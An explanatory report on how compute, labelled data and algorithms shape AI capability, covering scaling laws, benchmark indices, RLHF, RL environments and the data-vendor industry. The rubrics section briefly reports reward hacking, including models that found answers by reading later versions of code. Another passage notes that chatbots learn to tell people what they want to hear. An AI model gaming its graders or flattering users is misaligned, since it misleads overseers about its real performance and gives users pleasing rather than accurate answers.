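# How compute, labelled data and algorithms together determine what AI developers and governments can do, and why outsiders struggle to estimate it

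## What are compute, labelled data and algorithms?

Developers build today's artificial intelligence (AI) by machine learning. They write a program that adjusts itself until it does a task well on many examples, instead of writing out rules for the task. How well the program does the task depends mostly on the computing power used to adjust it (called "compute"), the examples (the data) and the method of adjustment (the algorithm). Governments, investors and rival companies try to measure all three, since they give a rough idea of what a developer can build. Developers publish less and less about them, so much of what outsiders know is estimated.

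The best-known statement of the idea is a 2020 report by the political scientist Ben Buchanan, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Buchanan wrote, "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data," and told policymakers that this sentence held everything they needed to know. He called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad. His example was GPT-3, a text generator from OpenAI. Its engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, and used them to train a program with around 175 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, to predict the next word.

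The triad is a simplification, and other lists are longer. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government, put talent first, because people create and manage everything else. Buchanan used the triad to argue that Washington should worry less about data and more about computing power, in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article from the same summer. Years later, he told ChinaTalk, a publication on technology and China, that this view came from the "scaling laws", patterns that link the size of a training effort to the quality of its result.

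### Units for the three inputs

"Compute" can mean the chips themselves, their speed, or the work they do. The unit of work is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Researchers describe a training run, one complete process of fitting a model to data, by its total FLOP. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 gives a total of about 3 × 10²³, or 300 million quadrillion. Buchanan's report describes the machines as performing "quadrillions of calculations", a much smaller number.

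A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a developer's stock of chips is usually counted in H100-equivalents. The H100, which Nvidia released in 2022, performs at its peak about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in the low-precision arithmetic common in training. A chip with half that speed counts as half an H100-equivalent. At full speed, one H100 would take about ten years to do GPT-3's training, and a thousand would take less than four days. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) also warn in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, that one chip's advantage over another in running a finished model can be much larger than a comparison of raw FLOP per second suggests.

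Developers count text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and labelled data in examples. Each example is a piece of data to which a person or a program has attached the right answer, a preference or a grade, such as a photograph with the word "leopard" or two replies to a question with the better one marked. Learning from such examples is called supervised learning. Gregory Allen wrote in *Understanding Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a guide for the US Department of Defense, that it performs extremely well but that enough labelled data can be difficult and slow to get. Nobody has to label ordinary text to train a model to predict the next word, because the next word is already on the page.

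Algorithms include the design of the model, the procedure that trains it, and many related techniques. They have no natural unit, but researchers can measure how much compute a better algorithm saves. Suppose a developer needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score with last year's methods and 2.5 × 10²³ with this year's. The new methods are four times as efficient, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP with them is equivalent to a run of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the old ones. This product of FLOP and efficiency is called effective compute.

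### How developers make a language model

Current AI systems use deep learning algorithms, which the *International AI Safety Report* explains (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A deep learning model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units ("neurons") joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths, called weights, make up most of the model's parameters. Nearly all leading models use a network design called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism lets the model pick out which earlier parts of a text matter most for the part it is processing.

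Before training, staff and contractors collect the raw text, remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. In pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The program works backwards through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the penalty, then adjusts every weight slightly to lower it. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Bengio and colleagues estimate that pre-training a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

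Developers follow the average penalty closely, often in the form of perplexity, which is *e* raised to that average. A perplexity of 5 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Developers normally keep these curves private, but in November 2026 OpenAI published how the perplexity of its pre-training had improved over time and urged other developers to do the same, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter.

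Pre-training produces a base model, which contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use because it simply continues text. Given a question, it may produce more questions. Post-training turns it into a model that answers. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as questions with good replies. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces answers, and the training program strengthens whatever led to high scores. The scores can come from people who compare answers (reinforcement learning from human feedback) or from an automatic check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct. A simulated task with a built-in check of this kind is called an RL environment. Post-training has traditionally needed much less compute than pre-training but much more human labour, though Bengio and colleagues note that artificially generated data has begun to reduce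 that labour.

Since late 2024, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to write out long intermediate steps, a "chain of thought", before they answer. These reasoning models need more compute both in training and each time someone uses them, and their performance can rise with the amount of compute the user is willing to use on a question. According to the same report, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and longer pre-training.

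### AlexNet, 2012

Modern training runs are too large and secret to examine in detail, but AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, is small and fully documented. Its success persuaded much of the field to take up deep learning. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built it at the University of Toronto and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They entered it in a yearly contest in which programs made five guesses at what each photograph showed, choosing from 1,000 categories. The score was the top-5 error, the share of photographs for which all five guesses were wrong.

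The labelled data came from ImageNet, which the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues first presented in 2009. They had gathered pictures from the web and paid large numbers of online workers to check whether each one matched its label. The contest used part of the collection, with about 1.2 million images for training and separate sets for tuning and the final test.

The compute for AlexNet came from two Nvidia GTX 580s, graphics cards made for video games. The network had 60 million parameters and was too large to train in the three gigabytes of memory on one card, so the team put half of it on each. Ninety passes through the images took five to six days. Each card could perform about 1.6 × 10¹² FLOP per second, so at full speed the two could have performed about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time. Counting the arithmetic the network needed gives a lower figure, about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A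 single H100 could in principle do that much in under ten minutes, and GPT-3's training used more than half a million times as much.

As for algorithms, AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across the whole image instead of learning separate ones for every position. Its neurons used a simple rule that passes on positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. In the team's trial on a smaller set of images, a network with this rule reached a given error rate six times faster than one with the smooth curve that was then usual. To keep the network from memorising its training images, the team used dropout, which switched off a random half of the neurons in certain layers at each training step. They also cropped, mirrored and recoloured the images at random, so that the network rarely received the same one twice.

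AlexNet's top-5 error was 15.3 percent, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. The winning entry averaged the answers of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger portion of ImageNet, so the gap slightly overstates a single network's lead. A single network had an error of about 18 percent on the validation images, which would still have won easily.

Everyone in the contest had the same 1.2 million images, and the runner-up used them with classifiers that relied on hand-designed image features, so labelled data alone does not explain the result. The hardware alone does not explain it either. It had been on sale to gamers since 2010, and a Swiss group under Jürgen Schmidhuber had already trained convolutional networks on graphics chips and won smaller contests with them. Convolutional networks, the central algorithm, were older still. Yann LeCun and colleagues had used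 them to read handwritten digits in 1989, when there was no set of labelled photographs on this scale and no machine that could have worked through one. The only really recent ingredient was dropout, which Hinton's group had published a few months before. Krizhevsky and his co-authors thought their results would improve with just faster chips and bigger datasets.

### How researchers measure capability

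The ImageNet contest was a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored in a fixed way so that different systems can be compared. Language models have hundreds of benchmarks, covering tasks from school arithmetic to repairing real software. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near full marks. At its release in March 2023, GPT-4 scored 92 percent on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of a hard American contest for secondary-school students. In August 2025, GPT-5 scored 87 percent on the mock contest and 25 percent on FrontierMath, which contains problems up to research level. GSM8K is too easy, and FrontierMath too hard, to measure the full gap between the two models.

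The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, joins such tests into one scale. It is the measure of capability that comes up most often in the chapters that follow. The method first appeared in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, and it borrows from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different papers. If enough models have taken both test A and test B, their results reveal how much harder B is, and a model that took only B can then go on the same scale as one that took only A. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

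expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. When C equals D, the expected score is 50 percent. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59 and 72 percent respectively. A computer fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once from the published scores. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so researchers can fairly test afterwards how the index changes with either.

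The formula uses only the difference between C and D, so adding ten points to every model and every benchmark would change no prediction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, as is the size of a unit, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. According to Epoch AI, when the index began, a five-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR of how long a task, in human working time, an AI can complete.

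The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. When they tested the assumption on benchmarks with more than 25 results, the single number accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in scores on average. The errors followed a pattern, with Anthropic's Claude models doing better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one with images, and Google's Gemini models doing the reverse. So the index is a reasonable guide to general ability but a poor guide to any particular skill. It also has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines, including that developers tend to train models towards well-known tests.

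According to Epoch AI, the frontier (the best models at any given time) rose by about 6 points a year on this scale before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and has risen by about 14 a year since. GPT-4 scores 126. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, compared with about 168 expected from the trend fitted to reasoning models up to June.

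## How do the three inputs combine?

Compute, data and algorithms multiply one another's effects. Suppose researchers find an algorithm that halves the compute needed to reach a given test score. A developer with 10²³ FLOP can now get a result that used to take 2 × 10²³, so the discovery is worth an extra 10²³ FLOP. To a developer with 10²⁵ FLOP, it is worth an extra 10²⁵, a hundred times as much. If the inputs added up instead, it would be worth the same to both. Data fits this pattern less neatly. A developer who is short of data can close part of the gap with more compute or better algorithms, but each further step takes a larger improvement in them.

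### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how well a model will do from its size, its data or its compute. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average penalty for poor guesses at the next token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) made these laws famous. The team, at OpenAI, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens, and found that the loss followed power laws. In a power law, multiplying an input by some factor lowers the loss by the same fraction, however large the input already is. Doubling the parameters lowered it by about 5 percent, and ten times the compute lowered it by about 11 percent. Each law held only while the other inputs were plentiful, and increasing model size or data alone brought diminishing returns.

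The same paper has a rule for estimating training compute. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working backwards through the layers to find the adjustments takes about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For GPT-3, which trained on about 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the total in OpenAI's paper. Many newer models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the rule counts only those.

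Under this rule, a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger and use 1.8 times as much text. Developers roughly followed this advice for two years. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both trained on about as much text as GPT-3.

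This turned out to be a mistake. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. They traced much of the disagreement to how Kaplan's team had set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. That team had used one learning-rate schedule for every run and read off losses partway through, so short runs looked worse than they would have with their own schedules. Many of the team's models were also very small.

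To test the new rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and over four times the text. Dividing the compute this way produced a better model. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. On a separate collection of 62 tasks, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four. Epoch AI puts Chinchilla at 111 on the Capabilities Index and Gopher at 104, although the margins of error on such old models are wide.

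One formula in the DeepMind paper implied that about 70 tokens per parameter would be best, although Chinchilla had been trained on 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from a published chart, fitted the formula again and got about 20. They found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The ratio of 20 is a guide to getting the lowest loss for a given training budget with one kind of text. Bi and colleagues, cited in the same paper, found that fewer tokens per parameter are enough when the text is of higher quality. A developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, because it costs less to run.

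### What 16 times the compute needs

At 20 tokens per parameter, the compute rule becomes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², where N is the number of parameters. A budget of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore enough to train a model of about 290 billion parameters on 5.8 trillion tokens. Because compute grows with N², a developer with 16 times the budget should use four times as many parameters and four times as many tokens, or about 1.15 trillion parameters and 23 trillion tokens.

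The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted gives an idea of what happens if the extra text does not exist. With D for the number of tokens, it is:

loss = 1.817 + 482 / N^0.3478 + 2,085 / D^0.3658

The constant 1.817 represents the unpredictability of the text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited data. Together these two terms are the excess loss, which a developer can reduce. A budget is best split when a 1 percent increase in size would lower the loss by the same amount as a 1 percent increase in data. The table compares three ways of using 16 times the compute.

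| Budget and use | Parameters | Tokens | Excess loss | Equivalent well-balanced budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, balanced | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion | 0.095 | 1× |
| 16 times as much, with new text | 1.15 trillion | 23 trillion | 0.058 | 16× |
| 16 times as much, same text four times | 1.15 trillion | 5.8 trillion, four passes | 0.058 | 15× |
| 16 times as much, all on a larger model | 4.6 trillion | 5.8 trillion, one pass | 0.064 | 9× |

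A developer who uses all the new compute to train a larger model, without adding data, loses almost half the value of that compute. The returns keep shrinking as the model grows, because the formula's data term stays at 0.045. Even a run with unlimited compute would do no better than a balanced run about 66 times the original size. The real figures are probably worse, because the formula comes from models of up to 16 billion parameters and fits badly when a model has very little text for its size. In the DeepMind data, some runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter had losses up to 70 percent higher than other runs with similar compute.

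Repeating the text works much better, at least for a while. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models, some on the same text many times over. One model of 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes through 44 billion tokens ended with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a model that made a single pass through 178 billion. Their formula for the value of repeated text is:

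effective tokens = U + U × 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the number of different tokens and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth 3.7 passes of fresh text, sixteen are worth about 10.5, and no number of passes is worth more than 16. This advice is also useful beyond the leading developers, because Muennighoff and colleagues note that most languages have orders of magnitude less text available than English. For a collection of 100 million tokens, about what exists for Basque or Slovenian after filtering, they more than halved the loss by using larger models and many passes, but this took around 7,000 times as much compute as a single well-balanced pass.

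Researchers still disagree about how to spend compute once text runs short. Muennighoff and colleagues recommended putting most of it into further passes over the same text. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) added a penalty for overfitting, which is when a model memorises its training text and does worse on anything new. With that penalty, repetition eventually does harm and a larger model is the better use of the compute. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula left this possibility out, so the newer work is the safer guide on this point. Developers can also paraphrase text or generate it with another model, both of which take compute, and *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) gives a law that covers these options as well as repetition.

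### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of compute used multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Suppose developer A uses 10²⁶ FLOP with ordinary methods. Developer B uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but its software is three times as efficient, so its effective compute is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This reduces A's lead from 10 times to about 3.3 times. A can train a model about 1.8 times as large as B's on about 1.8 times as much text, and its excess loss is 0.063 compared with B's 0.078.

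To match A's effective compute, B would need software ten times as efficient as A's. If A instead learns B's methods, A's effective compute triples and its lead over B returns to tenfold. B's advantage therefore depends on keeping its methods private or finding new ones, while A's depends on owning more chips.

The calculation assumes that better software reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Some algorithms reduce it by a larger factor as compute grows, which gives A a further advantage that a single efficiency figure doesn't reflect.

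### Why each step costs a multiple of the last

In the fitted formula, excess loss falls roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. Halving the excess loss takes about 50 times the compute, and halving it again takes about 2,500 times the original amount. The exponent is small partly because developers have to split any increase in compute between a larger model and more text. Language probably contributes too, since common patterns appear in almost any text while rarer facts and skills appear only in very large amounts of it.

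The same pattern appears between generations of models. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the previous generation, and so far more than all earlier generations combined. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion from February 2026, Ord argues that such gains must eventually end because inputs cannot grow exponentially forever.

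A small change in loss can matter a great deal. Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher at almost every task, though its perplexity on a set of Wikipedia articles was only slightly lower, at 7.16 compared with 7.75. Smaller developers also benefit from how loss changes with compute, because a developer with a tenth of the compute trains a model that is only somewhat worse.

### Scaling reinforcement learning

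The laws above describe pre-training. Reinforcement learning was a small part of training until recently. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, equal to 3.75 percent of the model's pre-training compute. OpenAI then used more than ten times as much reinforcement learning compute for o3 as for o1.

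Khatri and colleagues, most of them at Meta or universities, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a scaling law. They trained models mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. A power law fitted poorly, partly because a pass rate cannot exceed 100 percent, and an S-shaped curve fitted better:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^B)

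R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If B is 1, the model has made 75 percent of its possible gain at three times M and 90 percent at nine times M.

The ceiling depends on the method. When the team stored the numbers in the network's final layer at higher precision, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61, a level the less precise version would not have reached with any amount of compute. Some methods that did better with little compute did worse with a lot, so researchers can pick the wrong method from a small trial unless they fit the whole curve. With the best combination of methods, the team used the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run to predict the next 50,000, and the results closely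 matched. This is useful evidence that developers can plan such runs, although the model had only 8 billion parameters and the curve describes a fixed set of problems.

Later work has added model size to the laws. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) compared models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that larger ones learned more from the same amount of reinforcement-learning compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) presents a joint law for both stages that favours pre-training when the total budget is small and gives reinforcement learning a larger share as the budget rises. Its experiments included models of only 20 million parameters, so the trend is more useful than any exact split. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) adapted DeepMind's method of comparing different model sizes at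 equal compute. It tested its predictions at ten times the compute of the runs used to fit the laws, then used the laws to set up a run at 100 times.

### Scaling the compute spent on answers

Reasoning models also improve predictably as they use more compute while answering. When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published two charts of the model's score on AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for secondary-school students. Ord compared their slopes and found that about 100 times more compute at answering time raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, raising it from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Comparisons between o1, o3 and GPT-5 looked consistent with this, as ten times more reinforcement learning helped about as much as using three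 times as many tokens per answer.

Ord then compared both with pre-training. Two earlier estimates suggest that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more compute at answering time. Together, the two results suggest that a gain as large as the one between GPT-3 and GPT-4 would need about a million times more reinforcement learning. The early gains added little to total compute only because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold adds about 9 percent to the total. Once the two are equal, the same increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected the other leading developers to follow soon, with perhaps one or two increases left that would add little to their total compute.

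Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, mainly objects that the evidence is thin. The o1 charts had few points, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from their horizontal axes. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, their own recipe gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a widely used alternative. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen faster since reasoning models appeared, but the index doesn't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of pre-training, better data or longer answers, so it doesn't settle the dispute about the slope.

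Epoch AI agrees with Ord that when a model can already solve a task with enough effort, using extra compute to answer is often the more efficient choice. But a developer pays for training once and for answers every time someone asks a question. In one of Ord's examples, the reasoning model used chains of thought about 30 times longer than those of the ordinary model it probably came from. Ord expects such costs to burden developers as they rely more on longer answers, whereas Epoch AI expects them to fall quickly for any given level of ability, and estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months.

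### Where one input can replace another

Better algorithms can replace some data as well as some compute. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) found that diffusion models, which are trained to restore hidden words anywhere in a passage, learned more from repeated text than ordinary language models did. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay, a long-established technique that pulls the weights towards zero during training, cut the harm from repetition by about 70 percent.

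Better data can replace compute. The clearest case is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's BERT language model, which kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities and used about 3 percent of its training compute. The stronger model must still be trained first, so distillation saves compute only for the developer that copies it.

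Compute also helps developers find better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Khatri and colleagues used four times as much compute on their whole study as on their largest run. Epoch AI found that final training runs used less than half of the research and development compute at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. A developer with few chips can therefore fall behind on algorithms too, unless it can learn them from others.

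These substitutions stop working when an input is missing altogether. In reinforcement learning, a model that never solves a problem never earns a reward, so repeated attempts teach it almost nothing. In the method from *CoScale-RL* (2026), developers collect more worked solutions to the problems the model cannot yet solve and train on them directly. They increase the reinforcement-learning compute for those problems only after the model starts to succeed. Extra compute at answering time has a similar limit. According to Epoch AI, reinforcement learning has made possible some long tasks that earlier models could not complete however much of this compute they used.

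## What does labelled data add, and what does it cost?

The raw text used for pre-training doesn't indicate which of a model's possible answers a user would want. People add that information with labels, and the work has become harder as models have improved. In 2012 one word was enough to label an ImageNet photograph, whereas today a banker or lawyer may spend a week building a single exercise for a model to practise on.

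### From naming objects to ranking answers

Almost anyone can check whether a photograph shows a leopard, but labelling language takes more judgement. In 2022 the data company Surge AI relabelled GoEmotions, Google's collection of Reddit posts sorted by emotion, and judged 30 percent of the original labels severely wrong. According to a profile of Surge by Contrary Research, which studies private companies for investors, workers in India had marked "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite" as love. Surge sells labels, so it had a reason to find many errors. Still, a worker who knows English but not American sarcasm could easily make this one.

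A request for a poem or an explanation of a law has many acceptable answers, so developers began to ask people which of several answers was better. *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking produced between six and 36 pairwise comparisons.

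From these pairs the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a number. The formula is the S-shaped curve from the Capabilities Index with a slope of 1:

probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Here a and b are the reward model's scores for answers A and B. If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the predicted probability that the contractor prefers A is 73 percent. The penalty is 0.31 if the contractor preferred A and 1.31 if the contractor preferred B, so training pushes the scores towards the human ranking. The team then used the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning on another 31,000 prompts.

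Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred a full-sized InstructGPT, trained in the same way, to GPT-3 about 85 percent of the time, and its reinforcement learning used less than 2 percent as much compute as GPT-3's pre-training. The small model was better at answering the question, though it had no more knowledge than GPT-3. The training lowered scores on several standard tests of reading and translation, but mixing some ordinary pre-training back in recovered most of the loss.

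Two contractors agreed on which answer was better only about 73 percent of the time. *Feeding the machine*, a feature on the data industry, calls human preferences of this kind a crude signal. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, complains that public leaderboards where people vote on answers favour neat formatting and emojis over accuracy. Chatbots can also learn from careless human feedback to tell people what they want to hear.

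### AlphaFold 2 and fifty years of protein structures

OpenAI gathered InstructGPT's labels with a small team, but the labels behind AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, took scientists around the world about half a century to produce. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and its label is the position of its atoms. Laboratories work out these positions with X-rays and other techniques, and a single protein can take months or years. In 1971 researchers opened the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, with seven structures. Public money paid for much of the work that followed, and by 2020 the archive held about 170,000 structures, on which DeepMind trained its model. The archive's American managers have estimated that redoing a structure would cost about $100,000 on average, so redoing all of them would cost around $17 billion.

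DeepMind used modest compute by comparison, training AlphaFold 2 on 128 cores of Google's own AI chips over a few weeks. In a 2020 contest to predict protein structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published, the model's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best team's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

Every team in the contest could use the same archive, just as every team in AlexNet's contest had the same photographs, so the result also depended on DeepMind's algorithm. DeepMind used the algorithm to make more labels by predicting structures for about 350,000 other proteins. It then trained a new model on the confident predictions and the real structures together, which improved accuracy. This worked only because the first model had learned from real structures, which no company could have bought in a year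 or two.

### Rubrics and RL environments

There is no public archive of graded office work, so developers pay people to make the tasks. Many tasks come with a rubric, an expert's grading guide that gives points for each thing a good answer should contain. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better PowerPoint slides. A data company builds a clone of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and hires consultants and designers to write the rubric. This work takes a lot of expert time. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) describes how Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers, had 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience each spend five to ten days building simulated firms for one set of test tasks, a total of 1,280 to 2,560 working days.

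A small invented task can show how a grade changes a model's weights. The model must read a spreadsheet and write a note of at most two sentences about a company's growth. Sales were $40 million in 2020 and $64 million in 2025, so the compound annual growth rate, the steady yearly rate that would turn the first figure into the second, is 9.9 percent. The model makes four attempts, labelled A to D. In A and D it makes the common mistake of dividing the total growth of 60 percent by five, and reports 12 percent. Another program, often a language model, grades each attempt against the rubric.

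| Criterion | Points | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the growth rate as 9.9 percent | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Gives both sales figures | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Names both years | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Has at most two sentences | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Reward (total divided by 10) | | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Reward minus the average of 0.6 | | −0.1 | +0.4 | 0 | −0.3 |

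The training program uses the last row to adjust the weights, making the tokens of attempt B more likely and those of A and D less likely, in proportion to the numbers. Attempt C was average, so it changes nothing. The program does not use the reasons for a grade, so the sound parts of A become slightly less likely along with its wrong figure. The model learns the right calculation only because, over many attempts and tasks, the correct steps appear more often in the answers that score well.

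If all four attempts had scored the same, the last row would be all zeros and the model would learn nothing. Barber and Denain collected the views of 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for Epoch AI. They found that buyers want a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 or 3 percent of the time. One person suggested dropping a task when the success rate reaches about 70 percent.

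The grader can also be wrong. A careless grader might give the full five points to an attempt that said "9.9 percent, or 12 percent by a simpler method". Exploiting such gaps is called reward hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees most often named resistance to it as the mark of a good environment. In coding tasks, models have found the answer by looking at later versions of the same code.

For many coding tasks, programmers have already written automatic tests that can serve as graders. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how the makers of SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, used such tests. They began with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public code. They kept a change only if at least one test failed before it, every such test passed after it, and nothing else broke. After this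 and other filters, 21,336 tasks remained, or less than 5 percent. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from public code to train its V3.2 model. Developers want private code too, and Kourabi and Patel believe that some buyers acquire failed start-ups just for their code.

They also believe that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the first GPT-5 models on the same pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, about 18 months of improvement came from post-training. But OpenAI was increasing both its reinforcement-learning compute and its supply of tasks during that time, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

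### What vendors earn and developers spend

The companies that sell this work have grown very quickly. Contrary Research has gathered these figures for some of the largest.

| Vendor | Revenue | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $2 billion | Gross yearly rate, mid-2026 |
| Surge AI | $1.2 billion | Full year 2024 |
| Handshake | $1 billion | Gross yearly rate, 2026 |
| micro1 | $500 million | Gross yearly rate, August 2026 |
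| Turing | About $300 million | Yearly recurring revenue |
| Prime Intellect | Over $100 million | Yearly rate, July 2026 |

A gross yearly rate projects recent income over a full year and includes what the vendor pays its experts. Mercor was paying its contractors $1.5 million a day, or nearly $550 million a year, around the time of a data breach in March 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. Customers can also leave quickly. In June 2025, Meta bought 49 percent of Scale AI, then one of the biggest vendors. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI ended their contracts with Scale after the deal.

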